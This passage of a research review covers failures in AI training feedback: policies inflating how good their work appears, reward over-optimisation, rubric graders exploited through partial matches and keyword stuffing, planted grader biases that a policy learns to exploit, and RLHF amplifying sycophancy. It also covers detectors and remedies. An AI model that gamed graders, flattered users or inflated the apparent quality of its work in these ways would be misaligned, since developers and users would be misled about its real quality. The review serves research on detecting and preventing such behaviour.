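Lang and colleagues proved that moving from the best policy to the one that looks best must increase overestimation, reduce underestimation, or do both, unless one policy is both. They call the harmful form of increased overestimation "deceptive inflation". Reducing underestimation can also waste effort. For example, a child who vacuums whichever room the parents are in shows them more of the work without making the house any cleaner. They call it "overjustification" when a policy gives up real value to display its work like this.

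The proof covers only ideal policies and a single reviewer who reasons well from what they see, so it does not show how often real models will behave this way. It also assumes the reviewer's beliefs are fixed, while a real reviewer who discovered the hidden errors would stop trusting clean logs. Modeling what reviewers believe and correcting for those beliefs has been proposed as a remedy, but this remains mostly theoretical. Letting the reviewer open the backup where possible seems simpler, since more time or training would not help someone who can see only the log.

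### When experts disagree

In the examples so far, every answer had a correct verdict, even if the reviewer could not find it. But on some tasks, qualified people with the same information reach different verdicts. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 language models' answers to invented messages about mental health. After a 90-minute session to agree on standards, each psychiatrist rated every answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and potential harm.

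The three psychiatrists agreed poorly in their ratings. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in the ratings that comes from differences between the answers rather than from differences between raters or chance. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities, below the 0.40 that researchers usually treat as a minimum. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the overall figure from 0.27 to 0.53. Ratings also differed more on answers about suicide, where a mistake could do the most harm, than on answers about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

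Much of the disagreement between psychiatrists was consistent. For example, they rated whether each answer made the model's limits clear. One psychiatrist gave high marks only if the model reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, and so gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. Another thought it was enough to suggest professional help without claiming to provide therapy. Of the 170 answers that the second psychiatrist rated 4, the first rated 163 as 2. Averaging those two scores gives a 3, which represents neither view, and a reward model trained on such averages would learn a standard that no psychiatrist in the study held.

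A more precise rubric could make the ratings agree. For example, almost anyone can check whether an answer contains the words "I am an AI". But choosing that criterion means adopting the first psychiatrist's standard without evidence that it is the better one. Developers could at least make this choice openly, whereas averaging the ratings leaves it implicit.

The study shows that the gold label may depend on which expert supplies it. But it used only three psychiatrists, and the low correlations partly reflect how similar the answers were. If one rater gives nearly every answer the same mark, there is little variation for the others to agree with. The study therefore does not show that psychiatrists would fail to recognise a plainly dangerous answer.

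### Critics, debates and other aids

The main remedy researchers have tried is having another model help the reviewer. A reviewer who cannot find a bug in a long program may still be able to confirm it when shown the line. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues tested model-written critiques of summaries, and in 2024 OpenAI did the same for code with CriticGPT. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that such critiques help people find flaws, but that the critics sometimes invent problems. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models write answers that are harder to criticise, though they are also better critics.

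Elasky and colleagues measured the benefit of a critic, using weaker models as judges. A stronger model solved a programming or logic problem and defended its solution. In some runs, a critic also agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave reasons. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five model pairings. In those three, it cut the judge's false positive rate by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, with little change in how often the judge rejected right answers. In the example at the start of this section, cutting the false positive rate from 65% to 55% would raise the reward for an extra point of correctness from 0.25 to 0.35.

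The critic made no difference in the other two pairings. It was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the work less when it had a critique, taking the critic's opinion as evidence instead. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairings, but before relying on a critic, developers could test whether it is more accurate than the judge and whether the judge still checks the work as much after reading a critique. Further rounds of argument had no measurable benefit, so a single critique may be enough.

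Debate extends this idea by having two models argue for opposite answers. In earlier experiments, debate helped most when the judge could not see the source text but the debaters could quote from it. The advantage shrank when the judge also had the text, which suggests that much of the benefit came from finding evidence rather than from better judgment.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on 507 people. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject, such as mirror life, then read an exchange and chose again. The researchers selected participants so that about half started with a false belief about the subject. Among those who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among those who questioned a single model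 arguing for one answer, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

These figures are encouraging but modest. After the debate, people were still wrong 42% of the time on a question with two options. The debate group also started below chance, so it had more room to improve. The percentages correspond to groups of 92 and 80 people, which are small enough that the final nine-point difference could easily be random variation. There is better support for the finding that people who read a debate improved on their own first answers.

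Combining or filtering the verdicts helped more. When Carro and colleagues counted groups' votes after a debate, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. Discussion among the participants did not raise accuracy further. In a larger pool of people who had read debates, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 74.0% of those who reported at least 75% confidence. Developers could train only on confident verdicts, but they would lose feedback on the cases people found hardest.

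Debate had mixed effects on model judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while accuracy for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Developers would prefer to automate the judging, but the cheapest judges may be the easiest to mislead with arguments.

Help with checking can also make people less careful. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave human fact-checkers an AI assistant. The fact-checkers became more accurate, but they relied on the assistant too much when it displayed its verdict, confidence and explanation. Their trust was more appropriate when it showed only search results and evidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people reading detailed records of an agent's work missed small errors with large consequences. A new display helped them find errors faster, but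 seeing the agent's steps could also give them a reason to trust the agent too much.

An error may remain even after people notice it. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an AI system that rates teaching videos. When researchers planted errors in its ratings, experts caught 44% of them and wrongly objected to 10% of the sound ratings. The experts often recognised a problem without changing their own rating. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied people working with a coding agent in 71 cases where the code contained a defect that produced no error message. To succeed, they had to notice the defect, have it corrected and check the correction. Some failed even after seeing evidence that revealed the defect.

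Most of these studies test an aid on outputs from a model that was not trained against it. A model trained against the critic might learn to produce errors that the critic misses too, and the false positive rate could rise again. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that, apart from Saunders and colleagues, few researchers had tested their aids on subtle, misleading errors.

Researchers have begun to use debate during training, with models as judges. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) provides the first evidence that debate training leads to less reward hacking than ordinary training on AI feedback. In another experiment they cite, debate training with a weaker model as the judge made answers to math problems more accurate, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

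## What happens when a model is trained hard against an imperfect grader?

Human reviewers sometimes approve wrong answers, and so do the reward models and rubric graders that replace them during training. An automatic grader adds a further risk, because developers can run it on millions of outputs. If some feature earns undeserved credit, training is likely to find it and make it more common. Quality often improves at first, levels off and then falls while the score keeps rising, a pattern researchers call over-optimisation.

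### The rise and fall of true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure this carefully in language models. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project instead and defined its "gold" score as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels. They then optimised against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

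They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. They measured how far the outputs had moved from the starting model by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so choosing the best of 100 answers gives a $d$ of 1.9. These curves fitted the true reward:

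$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

Here $a$ sets how quickly true reward rises at first, and $b$ sets how quickly over-optimisation cancels the gain. Each method has its own values of $a$ and $b$.

If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.1$ for best-of-n, true reward is 1.6 at $d = 2$ and peaks at 2.5 when $d = 5$. It falls back to 1.6 at $d = 8$ and to zero at $d = 10$, where the model is no better than before optimisation. These values are illustrative. Reaching $d = 5$ would mean choosing the best of about 200 billion answers, and Gao and colleagues stopped at 60,000.

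True reward falls only when the link between proxy score and quality breaks down. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model whose training data contains only cases where longer answers are better. The model learns to reward length, and the policy then writes answers much longer than any in the data, past the point where extra length helps. Noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall. If the score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, half of any gain in the score is real. The score then overstates the improvement, but more optimisation still helps.

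Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the problem, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. The KL penalty, the standard defence, did not increase the true reward available at a given distance from the starting model, so it worked much like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning moved further from the starting model than best-of-n did for the same improvement, so a safe distance for one method is a poor guide to a safe distance for the other.

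Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much extra comparisons help. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and derived a rule for the largest achievable gain:

$$\text{gain} \propto \sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

$M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that training allows. If the rule held exactly, collecting 500 times as many comparisons would raise the ceiling set by the data by only about 40%. Developers should also let $K$ grow no faster than $\log M$, or they risk over-optimisation. The exact form is uncertain because a plain logarithm fitted almost as well as its square root, though growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted much worse. A further limitation is that Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted answers from the starting model instead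 of training a policy.

Both studies measure how far a proxy departs from the judgments it imitates. They leave out mistakes in the judgments themselves, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, so over-optimisation against real human feedback could be worse.

### Weak and strong rubric graders

A rubric makes the reward easier to inspect. Each criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault, and the grader returns $g_k = 1$ if the criterion holds and 0 if not. The reward is

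$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Suppose a rubric for a question about a child's fever gives 5 points for saying when to see a doctor, 3 for listing warning signs and −4 for stating a wrong dose, and totals are rescaled so that the lowest possible is 0 and the highest is 1. An answer that says when to see a doctor but gets the dose wrong scores 5/12, or 0.42. Correcting the dose would raise the score to 0.75, but adding the warning signs and leaving the wrong dose would raise it to 0.67, so extra content can make up for much of a dangerous error.

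In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Anas Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI examine what happens when a policy trains against this kind of reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical prompts and separately on about 19,800 science prompts. A program had generated the rubrics from reference answers, so human judgment influenced the reward only indirectly.

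Each policy trained with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers regularly checked the results with a panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) that played no part in training. They looked at criteria that the grader had started to credit since the previous check, 25 training steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits that all three panel members rejected:

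$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

The sums run over every criterion of every test prompt. $N$ is 1 for a newly credited criterion, and $J$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it.

| | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | stayed at 15–21% |
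| Exploitation rate, science | rose from 63% to 75% | stayed at 19–28% |

By the end of the runs with a weak grader, most of the policy's apparent learning was not real. The same thing happened in medicine with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

The exploitation rate may overstate how much the policy learned to exploit. A grader's verdict sometimes changes by chance, and if the change is a wrong acceptance, it counts as a new credit. As real improvements become rarer, these errors make up a larger share of new credits, so the rate could rise even if the policy had stopped changing. An outside test is therefore valuable. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the policy trained with the weak grader improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 in the second half of training, still above its starting score. The policy trained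 with the strong grader reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316.

### How graders go wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues had a model describe and sort all 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. The errors fell into three groups of similar size. The invented answers below illustrate each group using the same medical criterion. It requires an answer to state that plasma volume grows more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood.

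- **Partial satisfaction (36%).** An answer says that plasma grows more than red cell mass but never mentions dilution. The grader gives full credit for half of the requirement.
- **Treating the implicit as explicit (35%).** An answer says only that mild anaemia is normal in pregnancy. The grader infers the explanation and credits the answer for it.
- **Imprecise matching (29%).** An answer says that total blood volume rises in pregnancy. This is true and on the same subject, but it is a different claim.

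The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. Better graders evidently make the same kinds of mistakes less often. Splitting a criterion with two requirements into two criteria might prevent many errors of the first kind.

An optimiser can exploit a grader without changing the policy's weights. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic optimiser rewrote the instructions given to a model whose explanations a judge was scoring. The judge's scores depended heavily on certain keywords, so the optimiser instructed the model to begin every explanation with a stock paragraph full of them. This raised the scores even though the paragraph added nothing to the explanations.

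### When the rubric itself is incomplete

Even a perfect grader would reward only what is in the rubric. To test whether this matters, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the starting model and the medical policy trained with the strong grader. The three-model panel judged 500 pairs using the rubrics and preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same panel preferred the starting model on 78.4%.

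The judges without rubrics also rated each answer from 1 to 7.

| | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics help to explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Less than 9% went to criteria that checked for errors or unwanted content. During training, the policy met more of the criteria for including things and slightly fewer of those checking for errors or unwanted content, and its answers became almost three times as long. This imbalance in the rubrics is hard to avoid, because an expert can list what a good answer should contain but not every way an answer might mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues note that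 their evidence is correlational, as they did not train a policy on more balanced rubrics to see whether the decline would disappear.

The same three models gave both verdicts, so neither is more authoritative. The judges without rubrics were told to count false claims and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a longer one with several errors, which probably helped the starting model. But model judges are known to favour long answers, so their preference for the shorter ones here is some evidence that those answers were better.

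Independent evidence also supports parts of both verdicts. The trained model's higher HealthBench score suggests that it covered more of what physicians want. But as its answers met more of the content criteria, they also contained more incorrect claims. The proportion of incorrect claims did not rise, so the extra errors seem to come mainly from making more claims.

Training probably improved coverage but made the answers worse in ways the rubric mostly ignored. A doctor who wanted a thorough checklist might prefer the trained model's answers, but a worried patient probably would not, because they are three times as long and contain more mistakes. Experts could settle which model's answers are better overall by comparing whole answers without knowing which model wrote them. The study compared its panel with human experts only on single criteria, where the panel members agreed with experts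 about as well as experts usually agree with each other.

### Better graders and earlier stopping

The simplest remedy is to use a stronger grader. This lowered the exploitation rate and reduced the fall in overall quality, as judged without rubrics, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Developers often settle for a weak grader because a stronger one costs considerably more to run.

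Developers can easily overestimate a grader. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a judge whose instructions were adjusted until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time on 15 examples. On the full set of 54, it agreed only 51.9% of the time. Even a large test may overestimate a grader if the outputs being graded come from a model that was not trained against it.

Another way to strengthen a grader is to rely less on a language model's judgment. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in a simulated smartphone. Its grader compares every action that changes something in the simulation with a reference solution. It uses exact checks for details such as ID numbers and a language model for free text, with further checks to catch attempts to fool the model. On 450 hand-labelled runs, the grader agreed with the labels 98% of the time. A language model alone agreed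 72% of the time, and 47% of the runs it accepted had failed. A policy trained against that model would have had many mistakes to exploit.

A developer who has to use a weak grader could at least stop training before quality falls. The grader's own score is no help, since it keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no second grader. They show the policy the rubric, have it write answers, and then compute how probable those same answers are when the policy cannot see the rubric:

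$$\Delta = \text{average}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, \text{rubric})\big]$$

The average is per token, over answers $y$ that the policy wrote with the rubric in context. $\Delta$ starts well below zero and moves towards zero as the policy learns to follow the rubric without having it in context. When $\Delta$ stops rising, the policy has probably stopped learning anything useful.

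In all four main runs, $\Delta$ peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward. Using $\Delta$ to decide when to stop had little practical benefit in the medical runs with the weak grader, where stopping at the training grader's peak lost no more than 1.8% of the best panel reward. Stopping when $\Delta$ peaked lost at most 0.13%. $\Delta$ depends on the rubric, so it cannot measure anything the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong grader, $\Delta$ kept improving almost until the end, but the judges without rubrics preferred the starting model.

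### Making criteria harder to exploit

Developers can look for and fix gaps in a rubric before training begins. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with an automatic loop. One model writes an answer that satisfies every criterion but has a serious defect, and a separate judge confirms the defect. For example, if a rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, the attacker can add that Paris is in Asia. Another model then revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are intact. The loop runs for up to seven rounds.

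In tests on pairs of answers where one was known to be better, RubricArmor's finished rubrics gave the better answer the higher score 77.1% of the time, counting ties as half. The figure was 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one step and 74.0% for the best competing method. Asking a model to imagine attacks without writing the bad answers raised the one-step figure only to 71.7%, so writing them out seems to matter. RubricArmor also gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons after reinforcement learning. However, the same small model serves as attacker, judge, repairer and reviewer, so a defect it cannot detect will survive every round.

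*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves the rubric unchanged but ignores a random 30% to 50% of its criteria at each training step. It scores all 16 answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores are still comparable. A trick that satisfies only one criterion earns nothing when that criterion is ignored.

Suppose one answer beats its group's average by 4 points on a single criterion, and another beats it by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of dropping out, both answers keep an average lead of 2 points. But the first answer's lead is always either 4 or 0 (a standard deviation of 2), while the second's is usually between 1 and 3 (a standard deviation of 1). The reward for a narrow trick is therefore noisier, which should make the policy learn it more slowly. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and do not claim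 to have shown that it explains their results.

They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the grader and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger judge. The test prompts came from other datasets. For the largest model, the stronger judge's scores were as follows.

| | Best score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, all criteria | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine, about 50% dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% |
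| Science, all criteria | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, about 50% dropped | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. In science the score still fell by 16 points from its peak, compared with 22 without dropout. Stopping at the peak would have worked much better than continuing to train with dropout, so dropout is most useful when finding the peak isn't feasible.

The smaller gains could be due to chance, because nearly every result comes from one training run. The researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter medical model twice with half the criteria dropped, and it averaged 26.2% and 23.1%. With no criteria dropped, it averaged 23.2%. A gain of two or three points in medicine is therefore weak evidence, while the seven-point gain in science is more convincing.

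Rubrics often state the same requirement several times, which weakens dropout. If three criteria are near-copies and each has a 50% chance of dropping out, all three drop out together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues also tried dropping similar criteria as a block, and report further gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point gain compares a block run with the worse of the two medical runs just described, and the better of those two runs beat both block runs.

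A method called POW3R reweights criteria in the opposite way, giving more weight to those that best separate a group's answers. Its average score in medicine was 27.0%, below that of ordinary training, possibly because those are the criteria that the policy is learning to exploit.

### Detecting exploitation in training logs

Real graders have many overlapping biases, so it is hard to tell when a policy begins to exploit one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by building a known bias into the grader. Their testbed, CHERRL, adds a bonus of 0.5 to an ordinary rubric score whenever an answer has a chosen feature. The features are particular words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, and praise for the answer itself. Because the researchers record the ordinary score separately,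 they can see when it diverges from the score with the bonus.

Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the planted bias in six of eight training runs, which tested each of the four biases on two datasets. On HealthBench, the model's score rose from 42.8 to 47.4 after training without a planted bias, but fell to 36.1 when the reward favoured self-praise.

Exploitation began anywhere from step 68 to step 478. It started early when the feature was at least about as common in good answers as in poor ones, because training on the real task did nothing to discourage it. Self-praise was more common in poor answers at first, and the policy took more than 450 steps to exploit it on either dataset. A short trial run could therefore miss a bias that does great damage later.

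Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for the start of exploitation. It is given the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early answers with late ones to identify possible exploits, then narrows down when the change began. Its estimates were off by an average of 20 steps across the six runs. The coding assistant Claude Code, given the same logs, was off by 33 to 70 steps depending on the model behind it. Two simpler monitors that judged each step in isolation missed three of the six cases, probably because a flattering phrase looks harmless until it appears in every answer.

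In each of the six runs, the model exploited a single planted bias, so these figures don't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Wang and colleagues also didn't test the agent on several biases at once, which a developer with a real grader would face.

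## Which aspects of trustworthiness does preference training improve, and which does it harm?

People who compare two answers rarely think about privacy or stereotypes unless someone asks them to. A reward learned from their choices can make a model better or worse in these areas without anyone intending it.

### Five properties before and after training

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) measured five aspects of trustworthiness at each stage of training four open models: Pythia with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and Llama with 7 billion. The training data was about 100,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowd workers chose between two replies. The researchers first fine-tuned each model on the preferred replies, then trained one copy of the result with DPO and another with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement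 learning algorithm for RLHF.

The table gives averages over the four models. The changes in truthfulness and privacy are relative to the untrained model.

| Property | What the test counts | Change after PPO or DPO | Stage mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Worst of five continuations of a provocative sentence | No clear change | Fine-tuning raised it slightly, PPO and DPO lowered it |
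| Stereotypical bias | Agreement with 1,152 stereotyped statements | From under 40% to over 80% | Fine-tuning |
| Machine ethics | Failure to call 983 wrong actions wrong | From 56.8% to 38.3% (PPO) or 40.3% (DPO) | All stages helped |
| Truthfulness | Accuracy on 817 multiple-choice questions | Fell by 25% | Fine-tuning |
| Privacy | Disclosure of details the model should keep private | Rose by 12% | PPO and DPO |

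Only the ethics score clearly improved, and the gain may not reflect better moral judgment. The right answer was "yes, this is wrong" for all 983 actions in the ethics test and "no" for every stereotyped statement in the bias test, so a model that simply said yes more often would do better on ethics and worse on bias. The share of yes answers rose from about 43% to about 60% on ethics and from under 40% to over 80% on bias. Li and colleagues suggest that the bias result reflects a growing tendency to agree with users, but they do not consider whether the same tendency explains the ethics result. Adding some harmless actions to the ethics test would show whether it does.

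The toxicity result shows that the two kinds of training can have opposite effects. A commercial toxicity detector gave high scores to 5.7% of the preferred replies and 8.6% of the rejected ones. Fine-tuning on the preferred replies therefore teaches a model some toxic language. PPO and DPO instead use the comparison between the two replies, which on average favours the less toxic one.

To find out which training examples were responsible, Li and colleagues used influence functions. These estimate how the loss on a test example $z'$ would change if a training example $z$ counted for slightly more:

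$$\mathcal{I}(z,z') = -\,\nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

$\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss, the direction in parameter space that increases the loss fastest, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Roughly, two examples with similar gradients change the model in similar ways, so giving more weight to one lowers the loss on the other. $H$ is far too large to compute for a model with billions of parameters, so the researchers used an approximation. They used the model's own outputs from before and after a training stage as test examples, then scored each training example by how strongly it pushed the model towards the observed change. For PPO, they applied the method to the reward model instead of the policy.

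Some of the examples they examined are plainly bad. In one, a user asks how to steal an identity, and the preferred reply recommends malware. In another, a user asks whether blonde people are dumb, and the preferred reply begins by saying that some stereotypes are well founded. But the researchers picked such examples by hand and then checked that their scores were mostly as expected. They did not retrain the model without them, so they have not shown that removing them would help.

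Li and colleagues tested small models from 2023, but they expect similar trends in larger ones because earlier tests found that larger models were not inherently more trustworthy. Those tests give reason to doubt that size alone would solve the problem, but they are weak evidence about models trained on different data. Developers of leading models were already adding safety labels to their preference data in 2023, so the study is better evidence about training on general-purpose comparisons than about current products. By contrast, InstructGPT's developers reported that it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, the benchmark on which Li and colleagues' models got worse. The two results are not directly comparable, however, because people judged InstructGPT's written answers, while Li and colleagues used multiple-choice questions.

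### How agreement earns reward

Researchers have studied the tendency to agree with users much more than the other harms. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All five praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" to correct answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, Llama 2's accuracy fell by 27%.

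Sharma and colleagues then looked for the cause in 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF. GPT-4 labelled each pair of replies on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. People also tended to prefer the more truthful reply.

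The reward model for Claude 2 had a similar mixture of preferences. Researchers tested it on 266 common misconceptions, each paired with a persuasive reply that endorsed the mistake. It scored that reply higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time.

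Yet optimising against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. In one test, the user asked for an analysis of a poem but credited it to the wrong poet. Responses repeated the user's error less often with best-of-n sampling, but more often as Claude 2's reinforcement learning progressed.

### When optimisation amplifies it

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived a condition that helps to explain such mixed results. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let $p$ be the chance that the reference model agrees with it, and $p'$ the chance after training. Using the exact solution of the RLHF objective given earlier, with $\beta$ again as the strength of the penalty,

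$$p'-p=\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0},\qquad m_a=\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid a\big]$$

where $m_1$ averages over answers that agree with the user and $m_0$ over answers that do not. Sycophancy rises exactly when $m_1>m_0$. The factor $p(1-p)$ means that training changes little if the reference model almost never agrees, unless the difference in reward is very large.

Suppose the reference model agrees 30% of the time and every agreeing answer scores half a point more than every correction. Training raises agreement to 41% when $\beta=1$ and to 98% when $\beta=0.1$.

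Average scores can mislead because the exponential gives the most weight to the highest scores. Suppose instead that every correction scores 1, while agreeing answers usually score 0 but one in ten is charming enough to score 3. Corrections then average 1 and agreeing answers average 0.3. With a strong penalty, $\beta=2$, training lowers agreement from 30% to 26%. With $\beta=1$ agreement rises to 31%, and with $\beta=0.5$ it rises to 71%. A developer who checked a lightly trained model could conclude that the reward discouraged sycophancy, then train harder and increase it.

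Under light training, only the average scores matter, and Shapira and colleagues trace these back to the raters. If the Bradley–Terry model describes people's choices exactly and there is unlimited data, agreeing answers get the higher average reward when

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(\text{rater prefers the agreeing answer})}{P(\text{rater prefers the correction})}\right]>0$$

where the average runs over pairs containing one answer of each kind. A majority for agreement is not enough. If raters chose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average would be about −0.1 and light training would favour corrections. A few excellent corrections can outweigh many mild preferences for flattery.

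To see how often real rewards favour agreement, the researchers used public reward models to score 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections for each prompt. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. As $n$ grew, best-of-n sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. However, the researchers had told a model which side to take when writing the answers, and its ordinary answers might score differently.

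They also derive the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing sycophancy, a penalty of $\beta\log(m_1/m_0)$ on agreeing answers whenever that number is positive. They have not tested it in training. The penalty requires an automatic detector of agreement with false beliefs, and the policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, as with any other grader.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be greater when users rate replies to their own messages than when independent raters do. A user whose prompt contains a misconception probably believes it, and will tend to prefer answers that share it.

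### Do people actually prefer agreement?

Agreement is often the right response, so counting how often people prefer it can exaggerate the problem. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate warranted from unwarranted agreement. They used a model to grade how far each reply endorsed the user's claim and whether the claim deserved endorsement. On a first set of 299 examples, the model's grades matched the majority of three human labellers 92% of the time.

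The Meta researchers applied it to three preference datasets. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable reply was preferred than the less agreeable one.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
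| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often appropriate, which undermines the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter. Their conclusion fits the data from HH-RLHF and from Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries. It fits Chatbot Arena less well, because the preference for agreement there was stronger for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones. Arena voters rate replies to their own prompts, so this result is consistent with Shapira and colleagues' conjecture, but the datasets differ in many other ways. For instance, HH-RLHF workers chose replies as if they had written the requests themselves.

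A weak preference can still matter after optimisation because of the exponential in the solution. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on the three datasets, so they cannot say how much sycophancy each would produce.

The researchers chose 20 values, including empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make a grader favour agreement, and had Claude Opus write a rubric for each. Their instructions did not mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony still rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, they also wrote a second rubric that rewarded its opposite. They then trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B on each rubric.

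After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites and 37.9% for a neutral rubric. The 3.0-point gap between the values and their opposites was small, but it had the same sign for all 20 values and had grown throughout training, from 0.3 points at step 10 to 1.7 at step 500. Rubrics for 20 randomly chosen values raised sycophancy in some cases and lowered it in others. A rubric author who wants kind answers can evidently reward deference by accident, but these figures do not measure how often that happens in practice.

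### Which stage of training is responsible?

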